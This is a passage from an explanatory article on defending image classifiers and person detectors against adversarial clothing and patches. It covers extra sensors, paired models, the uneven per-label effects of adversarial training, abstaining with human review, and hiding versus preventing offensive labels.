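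In Zhang and colleagues' test, the outfit made for three versions succeeded against every defence in more than 80% of frames when the wearer faced the camera. Most defences did better when the wearer stood side-on, so a second camera at a right angle should help more than extra frames from the same camera.

A system can also keep track of a moving object when its label changes, which the software in the Uber test car failed to do. Tracking makes a wrong label matter less but doesn't correct it.

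Other sensors can confirm that something the size of an adult is present. A printed pattern doesn't change the distance a laser scanner measures, and it has little effect on body heat. But heat cameras can also be fooled, as the infrared patch that made CLIP output "zebra" shows. The check works only if the system has a rule for handling disagreement between sensors. A car can slow down for an unidentified object of human size, but a burglar alarm that reacts to every disagreement may produce more false alarms than its owner will tolerate.

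Running two models helps if the attacker prepared for only one. An operator could run the undefended Faster R-CNN alongside the adversarially trained version and accept "person" from either. The outfit made for the undefended detector would beat the pair in at most 5% of frames, because it beat the trained version in only 5%. The outfit made for three versions beat the two detectors in 96% and 65% of frames, so it must have beaten both in 61% to 65%. Adding the second model would also double the computation and add its own false "person" boxes.

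### Does everyone get the same protection?

Adversarial training can widen the gaps in accuracy between labels. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network with and without it on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures for each label. The table shows error rates for the two labels with the most errors and the two with the fewest under ordinary training.

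| Label | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, adversarial training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11% | 35% | 83% |
| Dog | 10% | 27% | 66% |
| Ship | 4% | 6% | 41% |
| Car | 2% | 6% | 34% |

With ordinary training, the attack fooled the network on every picture. Adversarial training protected cars far better than cats, and it also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures much more for cats.

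Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the pictures for one label vary little and those for the other vary a lot. The varied label is harder to recognise even without adversarial training. Adversarial training treats each picture as if it were ε closer to the other label, which shifts the best boundary towards the varied label. More of that label's pictures then end up on the wrong side, while accuracy on the other label improves. They prove this for linear classifiers and found similar gaps in experiments with other networks and datasets.

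*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) independently found the same pattern. It also tried giving some labels more weight in training, but this lowered overall accuracy or robustness. Xu and colleagues proposed limiting how far the error for any label may exceed the average. Later remedies include adapting the strength of the training attack to each label, according to *GF-Score* (2026). That paper also reports that robust accuracy can differ between labels by more than 30 percentage points, and it introduces a way to check trained models for such gaps without retraining or attacking them.

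Results for labels such as "cat" and "car" may not apply to groups of people, however. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face recognition system might protect ethnic groups unequally, but they didn't test this. The risk is plausible because CLIP gave photographs of Black people non-human labels more often even without an attack. If those photographs are harder for a model to recognise as people, adversarial training might help them least. Developers could check by measuring each group's errors before and after training, on both unaltered and attacked photographs, since a better overall average could hide a loss for a small group.

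### Declining to answer, and asking a person

A system can also withhold a label when its confidence is low, or when it gets different labels from masked copies of the image or from separate models. This has little downside in a photo app, where an unlabelled portrait harms nobody. Differing labels are a better trigger than low confidence, because attacks can produce the wrong label with high confidence.

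Xiang and colleagues point out that if a defence only detects patches, an attacker can make the system raise an alert every time and never give an answer. That would be a serious failure in a car without a human driver. A car that can't tell whether an object is a person or an animal should treat it as a person.

Human review suits rare, harmful labels in systems that can tolerate a delay. People have little trouble recognising a man in a patterned sweater, and the participants in Reznik and colleagues' experiment mostly agreed with one another even when robust classifiers didn't. But if a photo app gave animal labels to a million photographs of people, checking them at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours.

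That million is hard to find among all the correctly labelled pets. An app could send a picture for review only when an animal label and a detected face cover the same area, which would leave out most pictures of people with their dogs. The face detector would miss some people. Reviewers would also see private photographs, so users should have to agree to the review first.

### Preventing the label or hiding it

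Google's block on the label "gorilla" hid the error without preventing it. Preventing it would require the model to score "person" higher than any animal label for the same photograph. When other software uses the model's result, a person labelled "dog" may be left out of a search for "people" or fail to set off an alarm that ignores animals, even if the label never appears on a screen.

Hiding a label can still be the right emergency measure because it spares people an insult immediately, whereas retraining and testing a model takes time. To find out whether a company has since fixed the error, an auditor needs the model's unfiltered scores, which users of a finished product normally can't see.
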